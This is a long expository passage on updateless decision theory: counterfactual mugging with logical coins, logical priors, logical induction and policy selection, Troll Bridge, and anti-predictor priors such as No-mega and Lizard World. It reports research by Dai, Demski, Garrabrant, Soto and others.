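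Dai replied with a version in which Omega explains the setup before giving the digit, while the paperclip maximiser can't yet calculate it. Omega offers to replace the maximiser with an agent that will hand over control. By the maximiser's own estimate, accepting gives it an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰. Dai asked which decision theory would turn this down. His original UDT would accept the replacement, and his later version, UDT2, would hand over control without being replaced.

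Nesov then noticed that learning the digit seems to make the agent's prospects worse, whatever the digit is. An agent that knows it has won can get only 10¹⁰, and one that knows it has lost has nothing to bargain with. Two agents that don't know which of them has won could each hope for 10²⁰. That didn't sound right to him. He changed his mind, changed it back, and finally wrote that he no longer knew how to make decisions in problems like this. Dai replied that he was in a similar state.

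Slepnev also argued that, because about half of all logical coins land each way, an agent that meets many such problems does better by always handing over control. Nesov objected that this brings in players from other games. The problem should mention those players if they matter, and otherwise the agent should solve the problem as stated. Another reader, commenting on Slepnev's post, thought the paperclip maximiser should hand over control because, in a large enough reality, half of such encounters have the roles reversed, and staple maximisers who reason the same way will be making paperclips. That may be so, but those universes are real, and the agent can cooperate with them without caring about an impossible one.

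The case does remove Omega's prediction. But the offer is attractive only if the staple maximiser would have handed over control had the digit been even, and several readers took that to be part of the story. To judge whether the staple maximiser would have done so, the paperclip maximiser has to know how a staple maximiser behaves after verifying a false digit, which is jacobt's difficulty again. Dai's version with advance notice is stronger, because two agents who don't know the digit can sign a binding exchange, and each knows what the other has agreed to do. This version supports an exchange made before the digit is known, and only someone who already accepts the argument from precommitment will extend it to agents who never had the chance to sign one.

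Dai offered a practical counterpart in which two people are building an AI together but want different things from it. They could agree now on how much weight each person's goals get, before they know how powerful the AI will be or how many resources each goal will take. Or they could give it both sets of goals and let it work out a fair division later. Weights set now will probably look wrong once they learn these facts. But if they wait, one of them may turn out to have no bargaining power, and a trade that both would have welcomed earlier will no longer be available.

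### Building a logical prior

If an agent should keep its author's ignorance of some mathematics, it needs a prior that gives weight to contradictory worlds but still makes sense, and it must still be able to do arithmetic. Slepnev described the goal in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written in September 2013 after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. The agent should pay in a mugging over a digit of pi, but if offered an ordinary bet on the digit, it should calculate the digit first. Most of the ideas in it were his and Paul Christiano's.

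They started from a method that Christiano and Benja Fallenstein had devised for assigning probabilities to mathematical theories, where a theory is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. The method begins with no axioms and goes through all possible statements one by one. If the theory so far proves or disproves a statement, the method skips it. Otherwise, it adds either the statement or its negation at random. Every theory built this way is consistent, so a theory that contains the usual axioms of arithmetic never gives a wrong value for a digit of pi.

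To allow theories with false claims about pi's digits, the workshop participants relaxed the test and required only that a theory have no short proof of a contradiction. But the construction could then get stuck, because a theory could pass the test even if adding a statement and adding its negation would each create a short proof of a contradiction. The participants considered adjusting the earlier probabilities, but they couldn't guarantee that these would converge rather than oscillate forever, so they abandoned the attempt.

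Next they tried grading complete theories, which take a position on every statement. A theory's quality was the chance that it passes a randomly chosen consistency test, and a statement's quality was that of the best theory containing it. They could then say that A "counterfactually implies" B if "A and B" has the same quality as A alone, meaning that at least one of the best theories containing A also contains B.

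This definition allows contradictory answers. Let A be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms of arithmetic, and let B be the statement that A is consistent. A neither proves nor disproves B, so adding either B or its negation to A still gives a theory of quality 1. A therefore counterfactually implies both B and its negation under this definition, so Omega can't rely on it to determine whether the agent would have paid.

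The third attempt used the lengths of proofs. It generated proofs at random, with short ones more likely, and discarded the invalid ones. To find how likely an act was to lead to a certain payoff, it took the valid proofs that go from "the agent does this" to any statement about the agent's payoff, and calculated the share that end at the payoff in question. These shares always add up to 1, even if the theory is contradictory, such as Peano arithmetic with a false digit of pi added. The agent can therefore give half its weight to a theory in which the digit is even and half to one in which it is odd, and average over the two.

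This agent can still handle an ordinary bet badly. If a bet wins $20 when the digit is odd and loses $10 when it is even, the agent sees an average gain of $5 and accepts without calculating the digit. Dai's UDT2 fixed this by having the agent choose which program to run next instead of choosing an act. The program "calculate the digit, and accept only if it is odd" wins $20 in one theory and loses nothing in the other, for an average of $10, so the agent runs it. In the mugging, the program "calculate the digit, and refuse if it is even" forfeits the prize, so the agent runs the program that pays without calculating.

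Slepnev called this attempt successful, but he named the result UDT 1.5 rather than give it a whole version number, because it might be wrong. UDT 1.5 meets the workshop's target "given a suitable prior". The agent must still give weight to the right contradictory theories, and the method doesn't specify which ones those are.

Demski returned to the problem in 2016. He agreed that an agent should be updateless about mathematics, because otherwise "dumb" agents wouldn't want to become "smart" ones, but he couldn't see that the 2013 prior had the properties he wanted. In particular, he wanted an agent to treat a theorem the same way whether it proved the theorem itself or learned that another computer running the same logic had done so. He constructed a prior with this property for theorems stating that exactly one of a set of statements is true. If the agent conditions on such a theorem being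 provable, its probabilities for those statements add up to 1. He hadn't shown that the agent's beliefs would become consistent overall as it learned more theorems. Slepnev replied that he wasn't attached to his own prior and was glad someone was trying to improve on it.

The following year, in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski tried to do without a logical prior. He judged a policy by its average result over a long series of similar problems. If Omega uses consecutive digits of pi, about half of them are odd, and a policy of always paying averages $4,950 per problem. But if the series contains only the problems in which the digit is even, paying loses $100 every time. An agent that faces Omega over the 10,000th digit belongs to both series, and it can't tell from its situation which one to use. Demski concluded that the series plays much the same role as a prior, and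 suggested choosing the broader one when there is no reason to do otherwise.

### Updating on calculations only

Leong extended his symmetric case to digits in September 2020. Omega tells the agent the 10,000th digit of pi and predicts whether it would have paid if told the opposite parity. The payments are the same as with the coin, so an agent that always pays still ends up with $9,900. Leong avoided the undefined counterfactual by having Omega predict the agent's response to a message, which is well defined even when the message is false. He took the case as support for paying in Nesov's version too.

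But as with the coin, paying here doesn't commit anyone to paying in a mugging where the gain lies in another branch. An agent that can calculate the digit can also do better than always paying, by refusing when the message is true and paying when it is false. The real message is true, so the agent keeps its $100. The message in the prediction is false, so Omega predicts payment, and the agent ends up with $10,000.

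Demski preferred to avoid the problem by going back to the card game. Suppose a formula deals Alice's card, and neither she nor Bob can work out the result in advance. The formula then acts as a logical coin, but Bob only has to ask which cards a player like Alice would show, without imagining that the formula gave a different answer.

A reader of Soto's post proposed as a compromise that an agent be updateless about what it observes but update on what it calculates. It would pay in the original mugging but refuse after working out that the digit is even. Dai had described UDT in much this way in 2009. His agent doesn't update when Omega tells it the digit, and rules out a possibility only through its own computation.

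The reader's main reason was that such an agent never has an incentive to avoid thinking. Soto describes that incentive as a trade-off. If you might one day face a mugging over the trillionth digit of pi, you have a reason not to let your choices depend on that digit. But you can't foresee every situation in which knowing it would help. If you knew it would help only on a quiz show, you could resolve to calculate the digit there and forget it afterwards. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, since it can learn anything and still act as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the agent must decide in advance which of its later acts may depend on what it learns, and that it can get this wrong.

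The compromise does badly in muggings with logical coins. The reader accepted this because he expected such muggings to be rare, and thought an agent that foresaw one could build another agent to pay on its behalf. Soto answered that similar situations may be common in bargaining, and that an agent would have to make such arrangements before it had thought much about anything, so it might make bad ones.

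He also doubted that anyone can draw a clear line between calculations and observations. He cited W. V. Quine's 1951 paper *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, which denies a sharp boundary between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on how the world is. The reader replied that the line is clear, because whatever arrives through an agent's input channel is an observation and whatever the agent works out internally is a calculation. Another commenter suggested asking instead whether unlimited computing power would settle the matter without any evidence, as it would for a digit of pi but not for a coin toss.

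These two tests disagree when the agent reads the digit off a pocket calculator. The digit arrives through the input channel, but unlimited computing power would have settled it. By the first test, the agent pays Omega if it used a calculator and refuses if it did the same sum in its head. Demski's requirement that an agent treat its own proofs and another computer's alike was meant to exclude this kind of difference. The second test avoids it but has trouble with mixed cases. One of Slepnev's commenters imagined a fact about the world written on paper in a safe, whose combination the agent can find only by solving a mathematical problem. Before the agent opens the safe, its ignorance of the paper and its ignorance of the mathematics feel the same. Soto granted that the vagueness might not matter in practice if all the agents concerned classified things the same way.

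*Doubts about Updatelessness* instead draws the line at what the predictor holds fixed, which also settled whether to use the practice tosses in the earlier variant with a biased coin. Suppose that Omega asks for $1 if a certain bit is 0 and, if it is 1, pays $2 to an agent it predicts would have paid. The agent may first look at a second bit, which matches the first 75% of the time. Paying whatever the second bit shows is worth 50 cents on average. If Omega's prediction leaves the second bit unchanged, the agent should look, then pay if the second bit is 1 and refuse if it is 0, which is worth 62.5 cents on average. Otherwise it should settle on a policy before looking. In mathematics, an agent should likewise use every calculation whose result stays the same in the world Omega imagines, and be updateless about the rest. The rule is the same whether a fact came from a calculator or from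 the agent's own reasoning, but to follow it the agent must know which parts of mathematics Omega would alter.

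## Choosing a policy before the calculation is finished

An agent that hasn't yet calculated a digit doesn't know whether the digit is odd, so it doesn't have to pretend to be uncertain. If it chooses its policy at that point and keeps to it, its earlier ignorance can replace a specially built logical prior. Abram Demski (2017) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. His agent thinks briefly, chooses a policy, thinks for much longer, and then follows the policy in deciding what to do with the results.

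### A market in mathematical statements

Such an agent needs a way to guess at mathematical facts it hasn't worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives one that treats probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents for "the 10,000th digit of pi is odd" means a probability of 50%. The prices change from day to day, while a separate, slow process proves theorems one by one.

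The traders are computer programs that buy and sell at the day's prices. Suppose the price of "this digit of pi is a 7" is 15 cents for one distant digit after another. About a tenth of these statements are true, so a trader that sells one share in each makes an average of 5 cents a share and can go on doing so forever. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a logical inductor as a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits, given the process that supplies the theorems. A trader exploits the market if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

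If nobody has a quick way to predict distant digits of pi, the price of "is a 7" must settle near 10 cents and the price of "is odd" near 50 cents. Prices also come to reflect logical relations that the market can't yet check directly. If two statements about a program's output can't both be true, their prices should add up to no more than about $1 long before anyone has run the program.

Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that produces such prices, but they call it impractical. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. This is a serious weakness for an agent that has to choose its policy after running the algorithm only briefly.

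Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows why an agent that simply acts on the inductor's latest prices fails in a small mugging. The agent knows a bit that a powerful predictor doesn't know, and takes either $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take $5 on 0 and $10 on 1, which gives up an average of $2.50 for an even chance of the reward. But when the bit is 0, the agent has no reward to gain, and when the bit is 1, nothing the agent does now affects what it would have done on 0, so it learns to take $10 every time.

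A Bayesian agent could go back to its prior and choose a policy for both values of the bit. A logical inductor has earlier prices but no such prior. Its prices come from trading, and one can't recover an original distribution from them by removing the evidence.

### An early choice and a late act

Let P_n be the inductor's prices at stage n, when the agent has to act, and let f(n) be a much earlier stage. Demski suggests the logarithm of n as one possible f. The agent then does the following:

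1. It runs the inductor to stage m = f(n).
2. For each policy p on a list Π_n, it uses the prices at stage m to estimate how well p would do, and it picks the policy with the highest estimate.
3. It runs the inductor on to stage n.
4. It gives the prices P_n to the chosen policy and does what the policy prescribes.

In symbols,

best_n = argmax over p in Π_n of E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ),

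A(n) = best_n(P_n).

A(n) is the agent's act, U(x) is its utility in decision problem x, E_m is the expected value under the early prices, and "argmax" picks the p with the highest expected value. Each policy is a program that takes the late prices as input. The agent thus treats whatever it calculates between stages m and n as an observation and decides beforehand how to respond to it.

The formula uses x because n may be too large for the early market to have traded any statements about it. The early prices can still cover "a problem whose early stage is m". If f is the cube root, rounded down, and m is 1,000, x could be any whole number from 1,000,000,000 to 1,003,003,000. Demski expects this vagueness to do little harm, since the chosen policy can depend on the actual n when it is applied.

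The agent occasionally picks a policy at random, at moments its early prices can't predict. Garrabrant illustrates why this is needed with a choice between $5 and $10. A trader with most of the market's money could bet that taking the $10 would turn out badly, using contracts that are void if the agent doesn't take it. The agent trusts the prices and takes the $5, so the contracts are void and the trader loses nothing. If the agent sometimes takes the $10 anyway, the trader starts to lose money.

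The list of policies also has to grow, so that it eventually includes the best one, but not too fast, because an agent that picks the highest of many rough estimates will tend to pick an overestimate. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can find all the policies near the top and bet that they will do worse than their prices imply, which pushes those prices down. Demski didn't work out how slow the growth must be, but he thought some rate would probably work.

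### Three digits, and three answers

Suppose f(n) is 1,000 and n is a billion, so the agent takes 1,000 steps to choose its policy and a billion before it acts. Omega offers it the deal from *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* on three digits. The first takes ten steps to calculate, the second a million and the third a trillion. All three are even, but Omega doesn't tell the agent this. The agent knows the terms from the start, and at the end of its billion steps it must say, for each digit, whether it will hand over $100 if the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided Omega predicted that the agent would still agree after calculating that the digit was even. For simplicity, assume the early prices are right about the terms and give even odds on any digit the agent hasn't calculated.

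By step 1,000, the agent has long since calculated the first digit. It gives "odd" a probability of zero, so agreeing is worth −$100, refusing is worth $0, and the agent chooses a policy of refusing.

The agent chooses its policy before it has calculated the second digit. A policy of agreeing regardless of the late prices is worth $4,950, as with an ordinary coin. A policy of agreeing only if the calculation comes out odd is worth nothing, because Omega predicts what the agent would do if it came out even. The agent therefore chooses to agree in either case. By the time it has to answer, it has known for about 999 million steps that the digit is even, and it still pays.

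The third digit is still unknown after a billion steps. Agreeing is worth $4,950 by both the early and late prices, so the agent accepts the deal as it would any favourable bet.

| Steps to calculate the digit | Probability of "odd" at step 1,000 | Probability of "odd" at step 1 billion | Policy selection | Choosing by the latest prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0 | 0 | Refuses | Refuses |
| A million | 1/2 | 0 | Agrees and pays | Refuses |
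| A trillion | 1/2 | 1/2 | Agrees, as a bet | Agrees, as a bet |

If Omega announced that the third digit was even, the announcement would be an ordinary observation. The case would then be the original mugging with a coin, and an agent following a policy chosen at step 1,000 would pay, while one acting on its latest beliefs would refuse.

The method also gets ordinary bets right, which was a goal of the 2013 workshop on logical priors. When the agent is offered a bet that pays if the second digit is odd, it chooses at step 1,000 to look at the late prices and accept only if they show an odd digit. It then finds that the digit is even, so it declines.

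### How long to think first

To pay on the ten-step digit as well, the agent would have to choose its policy before step ten, using whatever beliefs it had then. Demski regards this as a real trade-off. The easier the coin is to calculate, the crazier the possibilities an agent must take seriously to pay. In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one reader imagined an Omega that would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4, and that asks for $1 because it isn't. An agent that found this attractive would have to choose its policy before it knew that the second prime is 3. There seems little reason to trust an agent that ignorant of arithmetic to compare an average gain of $50 with an average loss of 50 cents.

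Early beliefs can also be too crude for digits that are harder to calculate. In the earlier deal on the first digit of 2 to the power of 65,536, paying looks worthwhile only to an agent that knows how the first digits of such powers are distributed. An agent that chooses before learning this pattern gives even odds and refuses. It would do better to run the inductor for longer but stop before calculating the digit.

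In other cases there may be no natural place to stop. Demski's example is a mugging over whether a large, random-looking number is prime. Suppose the number has about a hundred digits, and Omega pays $10,000 if it is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. Roughly one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so paying loses about $56 on average. If the agent first checks that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number, the chance that it is prime rises to about 1.6%, and paying gains about $64 on average. If the agent then finds that 7 divides the number, paying loses $100. Each check is sensible, but nothing in the theory determines how many the agent should make before choosing a policy.

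A commenter on the same post raised a different difficulty. He modeled the agent and Omega as programs that search for proofs, and limited the agent to short proofs. The agent paid, but only because it couldn't work out what would follow if it refused. For all it knew, Omega might be able to prove that the digit was odd. Omega could then trivially prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays" about any agent, and would reward refusers too. The agent couldn't rule this out, because an agent too weak to calculate the digit is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to calculate. Demski replied that an inductor doesn't need a proof. It can guess from experience that a calculation is hard, and if it can't tell, it is right to allow for the possibility that the calculation is easy. The commenter agreed that this might work.

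In a comment on Demski's post on policy selection, Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent look for muggings at the very start and decide then what to do about them. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo proposed a chain, in which the agent uses its beliefs at stage f(f(n)) to decide how to use those at stage f(n), and uses those to decide how to use its beliefs at stage n. If f is the cube root, the agent's beliefs after ten steps would determine how it uses its beliefs after 1,000 steps to choose the policy. Martín Soto replied that each added stage gives more protection against knowing too much, but leaves more of the decision to a less competent chooser. He thinks the general problem has no solution, because an agent can pick the right moment to choose its policy only if it already knows which facts it should ignore,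 and to know that, it must either have thought for a long time or have been lucky with its prior.

Soto argues convincingly that no formula for f works everywhere, but his argument leaves open whether some choices of f are good for the problems an agent is likely to meet. Both he and Demski would look to human intuitions for guidance on that question. Demski warned that an AI that is too updateless could give up control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that is not updateless enough could miss valuable chances to cooperate.

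The agent could also put off the choice. At step 1,000 it can adopt the policy "think until step 500,000, then pick a policy", which would let it pay on the million-step digit with better-informed beliefs. Dai's UDT2 decides for itself in this way how long to think, although nobody has defined it as precisely. But as Demski wrote in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), the early beliefs must then at least be good enough for the agent to recognize how poor they are. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs at such an early stage.

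### A slow predictor and a troll

Policy selection also solves a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The predictor has less computing time than the agent, say a million steps compared with a billion, so the agent can repeat the predictor's calculation and learn what is in the opaque box before choosing. An agent that acts on its latest beliefs takes both boxes, since the contents are already fixed. The predictor learns to expect this and leaves the opaque box empty.

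If the agent instead chooses its policy at step 1,000, the predictor has time to repeat that choice and respond to it. The agent doesn't yet know the prediction, and a policy of taking one box whatever it later learns is worth $1 million, compared with $1,000 for taking both. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only one, a policy of taking both boxes 4% of the time earns $40 more on average than always taking one.

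In a related case, an agent may be unable to choose its policy early enough. A creator runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, which the agent dislikes but prefers to never existing. The agent plants them if it chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists. But it can never choose that early if its starting information includes facts about itself or data from its senses.

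The method fails on a problem called Troll Bridge, for which *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. In Demski's version, crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 5. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, whenever the agent crosses on one of its random trials. The agent should cross on all other occasions, but it can reason like this:

1. Suppose the inductor has found a proof by stage f(n) that crossing yields 0.
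2. The early prices then rate crossing below staying put, so the agent chooses a policy of staying put.
3. If it crosses anyway, it must be on a random trial, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if there is such a proof, crossing does yield 0.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. The agent can therefore prove that crossing yields 0.

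From then on the agent crosses only on random trials, and each explosion seems to confirm that it was right. A smaller f(n) delays this but can't prevent it, because f(n) keeps growing with n and the early inductor eventually finds the proof. *Troll Bridge* describes a similar agent that crosses safely and collects its reward for a long time, then finds the proof and stops crossing.

Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail, and the researcher Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money wanted to cross. Demski thought the trader would lose its money at once if the inductor assigns a statement 100% probability as soon as a proof appears, but he agreed that this needed checking. If the argument holds, the problem is how the agent judges acts it doesn't normally take, and choosing the policy earlier doesn't fix it.

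### A weak agent in charge of a strong one

In October 2017, a few weeks before Demski's proposal, Garrabrant argued in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* that updatelessness about mathematics is harder than the ordinary kind, whatever algorithm one uses. In the simple models where updatelessness makes clear sense, the agent knows all of mathematics from the beginning and learns only from observation, so it is never more capable than it was at the start. It can write down what to do after every possible observation, and its later selves can follow these instructions without thinking. In the original mugging, the only instruction they need is to pay if the coin lands tails.

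An agent that also learns mathematics has later selves that are smarter than it is. It can't list everything they might work out, so it has to choose a complicated program for them to run, which means handing control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand. A bigger table of instructions wouldn't solve this, because the agent has to calculate how well each table would do in order to compare them, and the results are further facts that it hadn't planned for.

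Garrabrant uses "robust delegation" for problems in which a limited agent, usually a human, tries to direct a stronger one, usually an AI. The limited agent starts out in control because it designs the stronger one, but it may lose that control. He argues that an agent's past and future selves will always want the same things only if a single centre of control governs them all. That centre must be simple enough for the agent to follow in its first steps, and the powerful later agent must keep working on the centre's behalf.

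In policy selection, that centre is the choice made at stage f(n). The early agent can sometimes delegate without understanding much. The policy "Do whatever P_n rates highest" takes little computation to choose, even if P_n reflects a billion steps of reasoning, and Demski observes that most of the interesting policies also leave most of the computation to P_n. But an agent that does whatever P_n rates highest refuses to pay in the case of the million-step digit. To pay, the early agent must also foresee when its stronger successor should not act on what it knows, and the early agent is least equipped for that kind of judgement.

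The choice made by policy selection is also final. In the conclusion to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski wrote that he was more excited about approaches that would break the concepts used there. He wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow without coming into conflict with its earlier self, and he doubted that policy selection would lead to one. By 2019 he saw thinking longer as itself a kind of updating. He still favoured being updateless about observations but no longer thought it made sense for mathematics, although he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

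### Inductors that already have the digit

One earlier attempt tried to give the agent a true prior instead of early prices. It used a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that is given no theorems and whose probabilities must be consistent at every stage. Conditioning it on the theorems of arithmetic turns it into a logical inductor for arithmetic. It therefore seems to provide a distribution from which an agent can learn mathematics by ordinary conditioning, which a logical inductor does not.

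The construction had two parts. One derived mathematical facts, and the other chose a policy using the universal inductor's probabilities before any of those facts came in. The agent then applied the policy to the facts.

This fails in the mugging because the universal inductor is uncertain about which mathematical theory holds, but hardly uncertain about the results of calculations. It gives more weight to sequences that shorter programs can print. A short program can print the digits of pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a long way and then departs from it needs a longer one. A powerful universal inductor's probabilities therefore already reflect the digits of pi, even if it hasn't learned that the axioms of arithmetic are true. Suppose describing the departure takes 20 extra bits, and each bit halves the weight. The false sequence then gets about a millionth of the weight of the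 true one. A $10,000 prize in the world where the false sequence holds is worth about one cent to the agent, so it refuses to risk $100 for it, even before deriving any facts.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) describes a universal inductor facing a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $1 if a distant digit has one value and pays $2 if it has the other. The inductor has run to its limit, as if it had thought forever, and has seen a long initial stretch of the digits, so it is nearly certain of the distant one. If Omega will ask for money, the agent adopts a policy of refusing and loses nothing. If Omega will pay, the agent adopts a policy of paying, which will never cost it anything, and collects $2. Over many digits it averages $1, while an agent that always pays averages 50 cents.

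The agent does this well only if Omega leaves its beliefs alone. To imagine the agent in a world where the digit is different, Omega has to alter the inductor, and there is no clean way to do that. The inductor's traders use every efficient method of calculating the digit, including algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. Some work in encrypted form, and some check their own results and report an error if anything has changed. To make all their calculations agree with the changed digit, Omega would have to falsify one related fact after another until it had changed all of mathematics. If it alters only the obvious calculations, it is judging the agent by beliefs that Omega itself has corrupted. The post concludes that policy selection can handle sufficiently hard digits, but not in a principled way.

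Both constructions fail because the inductor has the digit before the agent chooses. An inductor that has run forever is like the agent that had 1,000 steps to calculate a digit that takes ten. One reader of *Doubts about Updatelessness* made a similar objection. The reader pointed out that an inductor can't predict a digit if calculating it is hard enough, and that the mugging was always about questions the agent can't settle in advance.

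Another reader described a mugging in which Omega doesn't have to alter anything or imagine a false result, because it makes its estimate before anyone can calculate whether a certain digit is even. Omega estimates the probability q that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Later, when everybody can calculate the digit, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability q if it is even, and asks the agent for $1 if it is odd. An agent that is sure to pay earns an average of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. An agent will pay if it chooses its policy before the digit can be calculated. One that waits until it has calculated the digit will refuse, and if Omega foresees this, it sets q to zero.

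## Predictors who reward refusal, and one coin used every week

An updateless agent pays Omega because its prior gives weight to a world in which being a payer earns $10,000. But its prior may also give weight to worlds in which being a payer costs it money. In 2009, a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* described such a world, with a predictor called No-mega that is as trustworthy as Omega. No-mega asks the agent for nothing. It tells the agent about Omega's deal and predicts whether the agent would have paid if it had met Omega instead and been asked for $100. No-mega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have refused and nothing to one that would have paid.

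The commenter then imagined a box with a number p written on it. When the agent opens the box, No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses a fair coin and proceeds as usual. The agent can bind itself to a policy before opening the box, and the two policies are worth

EU(pay) = (1 − p) × $4,950,

EU(refuse) = p × $10,000.

Paying is better when p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. Another commenter did this calculation with a prize of 10 and a payment of 1, and got a threshold of 9/29, or about 0.31.

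Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If an agent thinks it has a one in a billion chance of meeting Omega and the same chance of meeting No-mega, then by its prior it should refuse, just as if the box were marked 0.5. It should pay only if No-mega is less than 49.5% as likely as Omega.

Nesov answered that he was proposing to pay the $100 only in the exact situation he had described, not whenever someone asked. This doesn't help against No-mega, which bases its reward on that same situation. Another reader invented a third predictor, which pays $10,000 to anyone No-mega wouldn't reward. If this predictor and No-mega are equally likely, payers and refusers expect the same amount from them, so payers come out ahead by the $4,950 they expect from Omega's deal.

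### Can the agent use the fact that Omega is there?

A natural reply is that Omega certainly exists, because it is standing in front of the agent, while No-mega is as unlikely as ever. A commenter objected that an updateless agent isn't supposed to update. *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a LessWrong post prompted by the same thread, turns this into a dilemma. Omega can convince the agent of its honesty only after they meet. If the agent updates on that meeting, it needs a reason not to update on the coin too. If it doesn't update, it has to follow whichever policy was best by its original prior, which also counts the possibility of No-mega.

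Dai's procedure leaves out only the worlds that run the same way whatever the agent does when Omega asks for $100 after tails. No-mega's world stays in at its full prior weight, because No-mega's payment depends on that response. A strict UDT agent therefore can't use Omega's presence to dismiss No-mega, for the same reason that it can't use tails to dismiss heads. One participant in the 2009 thread argued that seeing Omega is far more probable than seeing Omega while No-mega watches, but then admitted assuming that a response to Omega matters only in worlds where Omega exists.

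Readers of the post proposed two solutions. One reader said that an agent with a broad prior would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. This is plausible, since a description of No-mega has to include Omega's deal as well as No-mega's own rule. The author replied that other probabilities matter too, and doubted that anyone knows enough to say which policy UDT would choose under a given prior.

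Another reader argued that thought experiments exist to test particular features of a decision theory, so we can agree to ignore other situations. If the prior turned out to favour anti-muggers, the reader said, we should change the thought experiment. This is a fair defence of counterfactual mugging as a test, but it makes "updateless agents pay" a claim about agents whose priors were chosen by whoever set the problem, to include Omega's honesty but not the result of the toss.

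In 2024, Abram Demski made this choice of prior his main subject in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. The usual story says only that Omega tells you the coin landed tails, and the theorist then constructs a prior with even odds. A real agent has no theorist to do this for it. Demski thinks a more realistic account has to assume three things:

- The agent has existed for some time and has learned a fair amount about the world.
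- It has enough evidence to be confident that it now faces this decision problem.
- Nothing else in its prior would sway its decision.

He finds the last assumption implausible for UDT.

### Lizard World

In Demski's example, an agent's prior gives even odds to living on Earth and living in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward an agent whose policy matches an updateful agent's, ignoring only how it responds to their own offer. If the agent is sure to face Omega's deal on Earth, paying Omega is worth 0.5 × $4,950, and refusing is worth half of whatever the lizards give. If they give more than $4,950, the agent refuses to pay Omega, even though it knows it is on Earth.

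Making Lizard World unlikely raises the price without solving the problem. If its prior probability is one in a million, the lizards' reward cancels the gain from paying when it reaches

$4,950 × 999,999 ≈ $4.95 billion.

This assumes that Omega is certain to appear on Earth. If the agent's prior also gives only a one in a million chance of ever meeting Omega, a policy of paying is worth about half a cent, and a lizard reward of $4,950 is again enough. The less likely a deal is under the agent's prior, the more easily another possibility in that prior can outweigh it.

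Designers can't keep Lizard World out of an agent's prior if they don't know what the agent will encounter. By Bayes' law, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the agent can learn that it lives in a certain kind of world only if its prior gave that kind of world some weight. The designers therefore have to include a great many worlds, and a prior that broad will contain Lizard World too.

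The standard broad prior comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the version for agents, which covers every environment that a computer can approximate in a certain way. It gives each program for such an environment a weight of 2 to the power of −K, where K is the program's complexity in bits, so 20 extra bits reduce the weight to about a millionth. This penalises complicated worlds, but the lizards don't have to be very complicated. If they reward updateful behaviour wherever it occurs, their program needn't describe Earth.

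There will also be worlds where the lizards reward paying, and perhaps these cancel out the worlds where they reward refusing, but they would have to do so almost exactly. If the lizards offer $4.95 trillion in each kind of world, a difference of one in a billion between the two probabilities is worth $4,950, as much as Omega's deal. There is no guarantee that the probabilities match that closely, or that any difference favours refusing.

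Agents that update can also have bad priors. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that starts with a Solomonoff-style prior and updates on everything it sees. For any computable policy, they construct a prior under which AIXI expects to go to "hell", where its reward is zero forever, if it departs from that policy. AIXI therefore follows the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. While it follows the policy, it sees the same things whether or not the threat of hell is real, so updating never makes the threat seem less likely.

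But AIXI fears something that could still be true of its own world. It could find out by departing from its policy once, and a teacher could also give it feedback on how good its options are. The agent on Earth already knows where it is. It refuses Omega because of the weight Lizard World had at the start, and no evidence will reduce that weight. A reasonable prior that updating would soon correct can therefore still be bad for an updateless agent.

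### One toss, used every week

Demski's other example needs no strange worlds. A coin lands tails, and an agent pays Omega $100. The next week Omega returns and asks for another $100, based on the same toss. On its third visit, it says it will come every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would also have come every week, and would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

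Judged by the prior, paying is as good a deal in every later week as in the first. The prize Omega would give in week 100 depends on whether the agent would pay in week 100, so refusing that week saves $100 with probability one half and loses $10,000 with probability one half. A policy's expected value is the sum of its expected values for each week, and the prior never changes, so a UDT agent never stops paying. Paying in only some weeks has an expected value between those of always paying and never paying.

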